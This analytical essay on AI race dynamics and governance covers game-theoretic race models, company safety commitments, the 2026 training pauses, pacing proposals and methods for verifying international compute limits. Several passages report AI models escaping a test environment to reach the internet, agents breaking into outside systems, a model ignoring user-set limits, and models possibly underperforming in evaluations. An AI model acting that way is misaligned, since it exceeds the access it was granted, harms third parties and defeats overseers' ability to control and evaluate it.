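In the game, a side either races or doesn't, but a real developer can be more or less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams that each choose how careful to be.

Each team has a capability, set at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then picks a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, so a less capable team can win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

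Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Each of the n teams then has a 1-in-n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety level, s, by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, the spread of capability. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, where e is the level of enmity. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases lowering safety only adds risk. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), where no team has a reason to change its safety level. If µ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety. More teams or more enmity lower the safety level at which the teams settle. A wider spread of capability raises it, because cutting corners then rarely changes who wins.

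The paper also has formulas for the case where each team knows its own capability and the case where everyone knows everyone's. With µ set at 2, they give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Knowing more about capabilities raises the risk in every column. When capabilities are public, the leading team can take precautions only in proportion to its lead, so it gives up nearly all of them if it is barely ahead. Five teams are more dangerous than two here, but extra teams make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

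In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, telling rivals how capable you are usually makes the race more dangerous, which looks bad for a body whose job is to inform. OpenAI chose to publish this kind of information in November 2026, when it reported its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the company calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and hopes it will become a shared measure. But Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't cover information about precautions, which is mostly what a testing body would supply. If teams could see each other's safety levels and respond to them, a careful team could make its caution depend on its rivals'. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can prevent the trust an agreement needs.

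The model also assumes that teams choose once, that the first AI settles everything, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Real companies release models every few months, so a careless company can lose customers and a slow one can catch up. OpenAI's agents also did their damage during a test, before anyone had won the race. A later model, *To regulate or not* (2019), spreads the race over many rounds, in which careful teams spend more and move more slowly, and distinguishes races that will end soon from longer ones. However, it assumes that risk falls only on the team that takes it, which is wrong for loss of control.

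### Promises and what companies did about them

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safeguards for increasingly capable models, and dropped a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and Transformer reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leader in the public version of the race model behaves very similarly.

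This is probably the clearest evidence that competition weakens restraint, because Anthropic had built its reputation on caution. But a company can drop a promise without doing what the promise ruled out, and Anthropic held back several times later in the year.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked 16 companies against eight commitments that the White House had obtained from them, mostly in 2023. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights from theft. The team turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

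The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%, while Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The average in that category was 17% according to the paper's summary but 22.9% in its results section.

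These scores measure disclosure, so a company that kept a promise without disclosing it would lose points. This is most likely to happen with security, because companies have good reasons not to describe their security measures. The study also gives little support to the idea that competition makes firms break their promises, because the six companies most involved in the race at the frontier had the six highest scores. It fits better with the explanation that companies keep promises when doing so is easy and visible.

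None of the eight commitments asked a company to stop building anything. The Seoul promise not to develop a model with uncontained risks would be a better test of restraint, but each company sets its own risk threshold, so an outsider would have trouble telling whether a company had kept the promise or had just set its threshold too high to matter.

### The pauses of 2026

The best evidence that companies can hold back alone is that two of them did, several times, in the second half of 2026.

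| Company and month | What it held back | What prompted it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Part of the training of its latest models, and its largest planned run | The Hugging Face breach | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber evaluations and its riskier training environments | Break-ins by its own models during tests | Several weeks |
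| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | Past the planned date in October |
| Anthropic, November | The start of its next model's main training run | No incident, according to the company | At least six weeks |

Sam Altman said the July breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August the company continued smaller training runs to check its models' behavior and its new safeguards. It also monitored its strongest models more closely, which it estimated would add about 20% to the computing power those models used, according to Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*.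 The extra computing continues after training resumes, so it may matter more in a race than the two-week pause.

The September pause began after a model in training escaped an environment that should have had no internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then had teams of agents attack its own systems. The agents found holes in almost every service that gave them limited internet access, so the company decided to train its most capable models with no internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

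OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume training. Redwood Research and METR, another outside evaluator, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told the two evaluators it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

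GPT-6.1 Astra is a slightly different case, because OpenAI held back a finished product. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported in late September that the model didn't reliably stay within the limits users had set in internal tests. An unreliable agent is also a bad product, so a company that cared only about its customers might have held it back too.

A company whose systems have just broken into other people's computers has reasons to stop that have little to do with humanity's future. It must find the fault, and it faces lawsuits and angry governments if the fault recurs. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The August and September pauses therefore show that companies will stop to repair a visible fault. They are weaker evidence that a company would stop if its model were dangerous but behaved well in tests.

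Anthropic's November delay comes closer to that case. It moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Dario Amodei said no security incident or credible fear of one prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, the delay could have used up about half of it. Smaller research projects continued during the delay, and outsiders have only the company's word for its original schedule.

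No company seems to have paused because another had. OpenAI complained on 30 November that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it made such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories kept to comparable standards. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an account hostile to Amodei's proposals. But nobody knows whether Google had a comparable safety problem. So far a company that paused has lost weeks but kept its competitive position, which suggests that companies can tolerate short pauses, though nobody has tried a long one.

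Anthropic's own plans give a rough idea of how much difference competition makes. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making later models more capable. This is a trial, meant as a first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people. Amodei wants the law to require about 60 to 90 days of every frontier developer, with the responsible agency able to extend the period, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). That is four to six times as long as the company will wait on its own. Part of the difference may be ordinary caution about an experiment, but the rest seems to reflect the competitive disadvantage of holding back before others do.

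### Slowing down together

Companies could try to solve this among themselves. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It supports safety research and publishes reports on good practice. OpenAI had promised the White House that it would establish or join a forum for shared standards, and it counted founding this one as keeping that promise. All 16 companies in the study by Wang and colleagues kept the promise by that measure, since each belonged to some forum, but only seven got credit for belonging to one that shared information about risks.

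In July 2026, over 1,200 employees of frontier American AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It urged the American government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

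The letter asks for the means to slow down but doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, so its signatories can disagree about whether the time has come. But the many employees who signed probably wouldn't want the government's help if they thought their companies could slow down on their own.

#### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI development and that the Hugging Face breach had shown what a swarm of badly behaved agents could do. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

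He also explained why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out attacks, so researchers could have learned little from them about preventing such behaviour. Today's models give them plenty to study, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Some banks already have government supervisors working inside them.
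2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would adopt the evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a release would limit misuse by customers but would not prevent accidents inside a laboratory, where the July breach began.

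So rivals did follow one another on the least demanding step, but even there the companies have been slow to give everything they promised. By the end of November they had let evaluators in but not given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets, according to thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, describes a way caution can spread without an agreement. Anthropic asks new employees who joined because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do so, Amodei writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, hiring raises the payoff for holding back and moves the industry closer to the second game. He admits that this "race to the top" works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead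 speeds up everyone else.

Amodei's opponents doubt that he should be the one to propose the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive suggested slowing it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicts that the rules would crush start-ups, and reports that Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. A contract that large is a real problem for an evaluator's independence. The complaint about motives is weaker, because Amodei doesn't ask the public to trust the companies. He wrote in September that the most effective way to pace AI is to regulate every American frontier developer, since regulation also covers those unwilling to cooperate.

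Others think Amodei asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligent AI. He responded to the November essay by repeating that the country must ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

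#### The White House Accord and antitrust law

The American industry has come closest to a joint commitment with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary pledge on outside auditors that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. The accord also covers internal controls and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press reported. These measures check each company's conduct but do not set a common pace for AI development.

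A common speed would raise a legal problem, because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. Such agreements usually harm customers, and a joint pause is an agreement to produce less, at least for a time. An article in Lawfare argues that a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry, but is also the kind of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns. Its author had argued in March that companies avoid working together on safety partly because they are unsure what the law allows.

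*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from before these events, describes four ways to organise a pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities:

- The developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers agree in advance to pause under certain conditions.
- One auditor tests several developers' models, and all of them pause if any model fails.
- The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

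The antitrust problem is worst in the two middle versions, since both depend on a deal between competitors. These versions would also help companies most in the second game, where each is willing to stop if the others do. Lawfare describes such a company, which says it would halt its most lucrative work if its competitors verifiably did the same. Congress could exempt safety agreements from the antitrust rules, or choose the fourth version, which would make the agreement unnecessary.

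Either would deal with American companies only. There is much less evidence about states, because neither the American nor the Chinese government has paused frontier development to see whether the other would follow. Amodei's third step would test that, but the early signs are poor. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called his plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and exclude it from global governance, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Beijing's suspicion is understandable, because Amodei is offering China a deal in which both countries slow down and the United States stays ahead. He wants the United States to seek cooperation with China while keeping its export controls on chips, and he recommends pacing partly because the United States could do it without losing its lead.

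## Could limits on AI be checked and enforced?

Amodei's third step, coordination with authoritarian governments, is limited by how well compliance can be checked. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a set amount of computation and let the other side monitor it. An inspector checking compliance would need to know who has the chips and what they are using them for. If the agreement also set duties for dangerous models, the inspector would need to know what each model can do.

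Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper mostly from the American research institute RAND, divide the job into four claims that all have to be true:

1. The developer really did the work it declared.
2. The declared models, data and code obey the rules.
3. Known data centres did no other large piece of AI work.
4. Nobody has a large hidden data centre.

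A government that wants to cheat will lie about whatever inspectors are worst at checking. Thorough inspections of declared data centres therefore achieve little if the government can easily hide another one.

### Finding the chips

New chips are relatively easy to track because so few companies can make them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think governments could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and could halt production if tracking failed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares such controls to the chemical weapons treaty, which controls the ingredients as well as the weapons.

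Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. That would be enough for a hundred hidden clusters of 10,000 chips, though many of the missing chips probably belong to ordinary small owners. An inspector who knows who owns a chip may still not know where it is. Epoch AI matched only 15% of the chips to particular sites, partly because it looked only for large sites.

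In July 2025 the American government recommended exploring features that would check the location of exported chips, but left the method and the cost open, according to Reuters' *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025). Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* reports that a House committee passed a bill in 2026 to require such tracking, and that the Senate's annual defence bill included a version of it. This would tell Washington about chips abroad, but a treaty would also need a way for Beijing to check chips in America. Some chips may also be getting past existing controls. In November Trump ordered his third crackdown of the year on suspected illegal transfers of Nvidia chips to China, according to Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?*.

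Satellite images can reveal large data centres without anyone's permission. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts around the clock and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. An automated classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer found every data centre in his sample above 10 megawatts and none of the four below it. The sample was small, but the cut-off is plausible because a site with 1,000 chips has the same sort of cooling as a hotel or hospital, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

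Electricity records have a similar limit, and inspectors need the power company's help to get them. Even at 10 megawatts, a steady load could also come from a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill.

All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. If a state does try, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They add that their lower figure comes from a single open study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

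Below that size, officials have to rely mostly on paperwork and informants. UA.News' *US prepares AI chip licensing for foreign data centers* describes a draft American rule for foreign data centres where Chinese companies might rent the chips. The rule would apply from roughly 750 H100s, and a satellite wouldn't reliably find a site that small. Exporters and operators would have to check who owns their customers.

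### Checking what the chips do

At a declared site, inspectors could start with the records of a training run. The developer would keep its code, its data and copies of the model from different stages. Inspectors would then repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the training on computers they trust and check whether the results nearly match. This can expose a false account of a declared run, but researchers still need better tests for faked records.

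Repeating a declared run can't expose a second run that the developer didn't declare. To find one, inspectors would have to account for all the work the chips could have done. Power sensors would help, because chips that use more electricity than the declared work requires are probably doing something else. But the estimate is rough, so a small secret project could fall within the margin of error. Inspectors could also install network taps, which record a sample of the data passing between chips. The most thorough taps would require companies to redesign the proprietary hardware around the chips.

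The chips could also keep records themselves. Some already offer confidential computing, in which two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. The pilot is encouraging, but everyone in it wanted the system to work, whereas a state that owned chips covered by a treaty might try to break it. Baker and colleagues point out that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component in 2020, and that people found 55 vulnerabilities in related Intel and AMD products in 2024.

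*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a way for two rival states to test each other's models without stealing them. The states would build and guard a neutral data centre together. Whenever a developer trained a model in its own country, monitored hardware would produce a short code that matched the model but revealed nothing about it. The developer would later load the model into the neutral centre, where a program would confirm that it matched the code and run the tests. Each government would learn only whether the model passed. A model might still perform below its real ability in the tests, which the report lists as an open problem.

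People in the field disagree about how much secrecy an inspected state can keep. *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) claims that new tools could make governance credible without exposing the secrets of states or firms. The War on the Rocks article predicts that any extra assurance will expose something valuable, and that better analysis software will make this worse because it can infer more from the same logs. The article cites the test-ban talks of early 1963, when Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't settle the number because it depended on how much doubt each government would accept. The treaty left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

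I think Harack is right that a model's contents could be kept secret, since a neutral data centre could protect code and weights, but too hopeful about other sensitive information. Inspectors who check that a rival has declared all its chips will learn how much computing power it has and where, which would be useful to a military.

### Asking the people involved

Three of Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 on Gemini. A government hiding a project of that size would need many people to keep it secret.

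Staff could also be stopped from reaching an inspector, so Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors run a secure office near the workplace. The employer would have to send relevant staff there regularly, and every visit would last equally long so that nobody could tell who had talked. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) also proposes money and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. It models the payments on an American programme for financial crime, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.

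These methods need no new technology, but nobody knows how reliable they would be. A state could evade them by using a small, loyal team and telling each member very little. Employees also have more to fear from reporting in some countries than in others, so an open society would probably reveal more about itself than it learned about a closed one. And as AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will know enough to report anything.

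Inspectors need to be able to follow up on tips. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and the host has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no state has ever used this power. Such a power would still be stronger than the procedure in MIRI's draft treaty, which would let the United States and China each block a visit to a suspected site.

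### What is ready, and what it would cost

| Method | What it can detect | How intrusive it is | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Missing or diverted chips | Owners disclose purchases and locations | Practical for new chips; older ones are a problem |
| Satellite images | Large sites that nobody has hidden | Low; no permission needed | In use |
| Electricity records | Large, steady power use | Power companies share customers' data | Possible now, with many false leads |
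| On-site inspection | Undeclared equipment, tampering | High; foreigners enter the site | Long practised for other technologies |
| Repeating parts of a training run | False accounts of declared work | High, unless a secure computer does it | Partly developed |
| Power sensors and network taps | Large undeclared jobs at known sites | High; devices throughout the data centre | Needs design, testing and manufacture |
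| Security features in chips | What each chip ran | Low if secure, very high if not | On some chips, but probably breakable |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Anything that enough people know | High for employees | Quick to start; reliability unknown |
| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | Done without consent | In use, but hard for other states to confirm |

Harack and colleagues concluded in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could after five years of serious effort. They think some devices beside the chips might take only several months of focused work to design, build and install. New features inside the chips would take several years to spread, and a rival could not easily confirm that they were harmless. Rules on AI-enabled weapons would be hard to check even after five years. The promise about military decisions that Trump and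 Xi reportedly made in Shenzhen may therefore be among the hardest agreements to verify.

Baker and colleagues are a little more cautious. They found a plausible answer to every problem they identified in their six layers, but say people could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The two reports share an author, Miles Brundage, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate teams.

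Nobody has published a full price for checking limits on AI. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s because of flawed security features would cost about $120 billion, at $30,000 each. Sensors would be cheaper, but precise monitoring might require one for every chip, and so millions of them. The grants they list for research on such hardware came to $4.1 million in 2024, with another $2 million to $10 million expected in 2025. amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* dates the field only to 2020, a month before the release of GPT-3. Five years may be a fair estimate for a serious programme, but grants of this size are too small to fund one.

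An agreement in the next year or two would therefore have to rely on satellites, intelligence, purchase records and people. These are best at finding large sites and projects, so a first agreement should probably cover only those.

### How likely detection has to be

Suppose a government gains 1 by cheating and loses 2 if caught. If the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth 1 − 2p on average, which is below zero only when p is more than one half.

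Several weak checks can together be good enough. If seven independent checks each catch a violation 10% of the time, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁷, or 48%, so the chance that at least one catches it is 52%. A cheater would then lose slightly on average. With six checks, the chance of detection is only 47%, and a cheater would still gain on average.

But the checks may not be independent. Suppose four of the seven rely on the same chip register, so that one false entry defeats them all. Those four then count as a single check, and the chance of detection falls to 34%. If all seven share one weakness, it falls to 10%, and adding an eighth check with the same weakness doesn't raise it. Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as largely independent, and staff might report someone who tampered with a sensor. But a small, loyal team at a hidden site would weaken all three layers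 that depend on people, and sensors at declared sites would not monitor the hidden one.

Deterrence also depends on whether the cheat expects to be punished if caught. If it sees a three-in-four chance that anyone will act, the expected penalty falls from 2 to 1.5, and the chance of detection has to exceed two-thirds, which takes eleven independent checks. If it sees only a one-in-two chance, the expected penalty is 1, the same as the gain, so cheating would not be a net loss even if detection were certain. Making the penalty more believable would then help more than buying sensors.

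Extra checks also bring more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags an honest state 2% of the time, at least one of seven independent checks will flag it about 13% of the time. A government that expected to be accused anyway would have less reason to comply.

### Where control of hardware runs out

These methods work best on projects that need many chips, but the number needed for a given ability keeps falling. MIRI's draft treaty assumes it falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 in about two years and 1,000 in about four. Soon after the second year, satellites would no longer reliably detect it.

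A chip register would remain effective for longer because it tracks each chip whatever the size of the cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the part of verification that will fail first. That is a good argument for starting a register before anyone agrees on a limit, because any chip that leaves the factory untracked may have to be found later. But their analysis leaves out gaming chips, which matter more as the requirements fall.

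MIRI's draft would also restrict research that makes training cheaper, but this research is much harder to detect than training itself. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 required less computing power than eight H100s provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Testing whether an idea works at full scale takes far more chips, so researchers would be easier to catch at that stage. Scher lists 28 measures that could help, from reviews of training code to sting operations. He guesses that a legal ban would cut frontier research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

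#### Running a model

Running a model can take far fewer chips than training it, and Baker and colleagues doubt that only large-scale use is dangerous. Most of their methods don't cover small-scale use. Security features or network taps might confirm that a closed model stays on known machines.

The records include what users typed, so inspecting them intrudes on customers as well as the developer. An honest company may also get a different answer when it repeats a request, because its system grouped the request with others or added numbers in a different order. Baker and colleagues found six causes of such mismatches and think developers could remove all of them, for example by recording every random choice.

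#### Models that anyone can download

Since nobody can recall an open-weight model, how long a restriction stays effective depends partly on how far open models trail the best closed ones. The gap varies by test but is usually months rather than years.

If it took six months for someone to publish a model with the same dangerous ability, a rule that let only a few licensed companies offer that ability would work for about six months. To last longer, the rule would also have to stop publication in every country with a capable open developer, including China.

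Six months could still help defenders, though more in computer security than in biology. Baker and colleagues see gaining such time as the long-run purpose of verification. They doubt that any agreement could keep a given ability out of reach forever, but think inspectors could monitor the most advanced AI while others prepare for the abilities to come.

Slowing only closed developers can give defenders less extra time than the length of the delay. Suppose closed developers would normally release a new ability six months before open developers, but they delay it by two months. If open developers would have reached it on their own, they still publish on the original date. Defenders then get no extra time before everyone has the ability, and their warning shrinks from six months to four. If open developers mostly learn from closed models, their release is delayed too, and defenders gain the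 full two months. Anyone who proposes a pause to gain time should say which of these they expect.

### Acting on a finding

An inspectorate would probably report to governments and leave the penalties to them, as the nuclear agency does. Its first finding would probably be ambiguous. For example, analysts might notice a building in a rival country with enough cooling and power for 10,000 chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate, then demand closer monitoring. If that fails, the inspectors could demand that the site shut down temporarily, and other states could impose a partial penalty.

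Even the first step requires someone to call, but in mid-November the incident channel between Washington and Beijing was still not operating. Officials relied largely on direct contact between senior figures, according to Reuters reporting in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

Governments would then have to decide whether a company had acted alone or on its government's orders. Baker and colleagues would judge this partly by who reports the violation. A government should usually notice a large violation on its own territory before foreigners do. A government that reports its own company probably didn't order the violation, while one that says nothing may be complicit.

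The other members could punish most countries by stopping chip sales, imposing sanctions or withdrawing shared technology. A great power is much harder to punish. The United States and China can each veto Security Council resolutions, and each would also have a veto under MIRI's draft. The United States has already barred China from buying its best chips, so it has fewer threats left to make. It could offer to sell more of them instead. Baker and colleagues suggest that checks on how buyers use exported chips could replace some of today's sweeping bans, which would give both Nvidia and Beijing a reason to want the checks.

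Engineers could also build the penalty into the hardware, with chips that slow down unless they regularly receive permission to run. Whoever gave that permission could cripple another country's computing by withholding it. Baker and colleagues would therefore require several parties to approve any action, but I doubt that either great power would let a foreign government share control of its chips.

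The most believable penalty for cheating is that the rival stops complying too. The rival needs nobody's consent to do so, and would probably want to after being cheated. But this ends the agreement for both sides, and it only deters a government that expects to be caught early. One that is a year ahead by the time anyone notices already has what it wanted. The penalty works fairly well for limits on long training runs at large sites, because inspectors have months to find a violation, but badly for limits on how people use a finished model.

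A weaker agreement would also be easier to enforce. If the two countries only had to declare their large runs and could then carry on, they would gain less by hiding one. If the gain were 0.5 instead of 1, with the same penalty of 2, the chance of detection would only have to exceed a quarter, which takes three of the independent one-in-ten checks instead of seven. The War on the Rocks article favours a bargain of this kind, but argues that the leading country would have little reason to join if it expected a large lead to last, because advance warning would mostly help the country behind.

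## Would one body do better than several?

An agreement that governments could check would still need somebody to run it. One new authority could run it alone, or the institutions that already deal with AI could divide the work. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked for guidance in the history of trade, climate and other international regimes. They call governance centralised to the degree that a single global institution houses the coordination, oversight or regulation of a subject. This definition covers more than centralised oversight, because an institution that only coordinates would count too.

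### Six considerations

The main argument for a single body is that it would have more power. The World Trade Organization (WTO) became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Environmental agreements are scattered, and some have worked against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged companies to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct this. AI governance seems scattered like environmental governance rather than centralised like trade. In 2026 the Paris Call, the Finnish-Norwegian Call, the G7's questionnaire and the US-China channel all dealt with incidents, and no organisation could make their sponsors agree on what an incident is.

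Taking part in one body is also cheaper than taking part in several. A government that wanted to follow AI diplomacy in 2026 needed people in New Delhi in February, Geneva and Shanghai in July, New York in September, and Paris and Bridgetown in November. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the seven members of the G7 belonged to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while a hundred states belonged to none. Cost is only part of the reason those states were absent, because some were never invited.

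Speed favours several bodies, because smaller groups tend to reach agreement faster. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The World AI Cooperation Organization went from proposal to signature in under a year, but its members didn't have to agree on any limit for developers. The Council of Europe's convention would bind its parties, and two years after it opened for signature only the EU had ratified it.

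Central institutions can also be brittle, because a company that wants to weaken the rules has only one organisation to win over. Cihon and colleagues mention undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. Having several bodies may not prevent this, though, since the rich can send people to all of them. Sam Altman or his company took part in the New Delhi summit, the G7 at Evian, the Security Council briefing, the White House Accord and the Paris Call, which few African governments could have matched.

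A single body also has to trade breadth of membership against depth of obligation, since stricter rules can keep states from joining. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement left out most legal obligations so that an American president could join without Senate approval, which weakened the agreement for everyone. With separate agreements, a great power can accept one duty and refuse the rest. The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI but has agreed to an incident channel with China, and it would probably have refused a package that contained both.

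Having several bodies also allows forum shopping, in which governments or firms take a subject to whichever institution suits them. This can help or hurt. Campaigners against landmines got their treaty by leaving a slow forum for a new one. Rich countries moved the dispute over intellectual property in trade from one UN body to another and then to the WTO, despite protests from poorer countries. AI companies now have a similar choice. Google and Meta signed the White House Accord but not the Paris Call, which has more demanding terms for developers.

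The need for coordination could favour either one body or several. A single institution makes coordination easier, but separate ones sometimes organise themselves, as dozens of trade agreements did before they coalesced into the WTO, though that took decades. In AI, the Paris Call's signatories plan to build their testing framework on the work of the network of institutes, which is a small but encouraging sign that separate bodies can coordinate.

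Cihon and colleagues concluded that the design of a central body matters more than whether to have one, and that locking in a bad design could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They wrote before ChatGPT and considered AI as a whole, from driverless cars to autonomous weapons. For frontier models alone, the weight of each consideration depends on the job. Defining an incident or a test is mostly a problem of coordination and cost, where one body has the advantage. A limit on training depends on two reluctant governments, so what they will accept matters much more than breadth.

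### Do treaties work?

A powerful institution is only worth founding if international agreements change what states do. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, gathered the quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries. They went through about 24,000 records and found 224 studies. Around 82 of these reported enough detail to combine statistically, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, as co-author Mathieu Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

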